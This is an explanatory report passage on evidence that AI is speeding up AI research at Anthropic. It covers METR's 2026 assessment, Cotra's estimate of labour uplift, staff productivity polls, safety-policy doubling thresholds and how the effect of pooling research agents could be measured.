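The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, which draws on internal data that outsiders don't normally see, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's version of the Epoch index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that METR estimates AI's share at 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

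By AI Impacts' formula, a year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a jump of 0.9 years. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could fit a single sudden step up at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. But when the unreleased models are included, progress looks faster throughout the period.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, tried to calculate how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

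1. Progress comes from better software and more computing. If the growth of computing hasn't sped up, software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to two or three times its earlier rate.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the increase needed now is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

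Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is weak confirmation because her estimate depends on simple assumptions that she calls very uncertain, and the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews. In May 2026, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and warned that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

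If we nevertheless take the polls at face value, the feedback may have become much stronger since Cunningham and colleagues calculated it. Staff reported about twice as much benefit from the new internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Doubling research effort would pass the 15% threshold if the new model were less than about five points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index. If labour is only half of research effort, the gap would have to be less than about two and a half points. Cunningham is also at METR, so his study and the Anthropic assessment don't come from entirely separate groups.

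METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give others a road map for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

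Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in appearing to progress quickly. It also had a reason not to declare that the pace of progress had doubled, because a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold in its safety policy. In September it had found no sustained doubling, and its documents for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In its share sale filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace has doubled.

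The result surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A 2025 pilot study by METR asked about growth in effective computing, which combines software quality with training computing. The median estimate of the chance that this growth would triple its pace by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among skilled forecasters. A 1.9-fold speed-up at one company doesn't meet that test, but it makes those low probabilities harder to defend.

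None of the published evidence shows how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from pooling. Its researchers may have combined improvements that many agents found separately, or one strong model may have helped each researcher work faster. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that AI companies don't systematically report how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. To measure the effect of pooling, a company could give similar groups of research agents the same model and computing budget, let only some groups share their findings, and repeat the comparison with each new model. If the sharing groups' advantage grew with each new model, sharing would be strengthening the feedback as well as speeding up the work.
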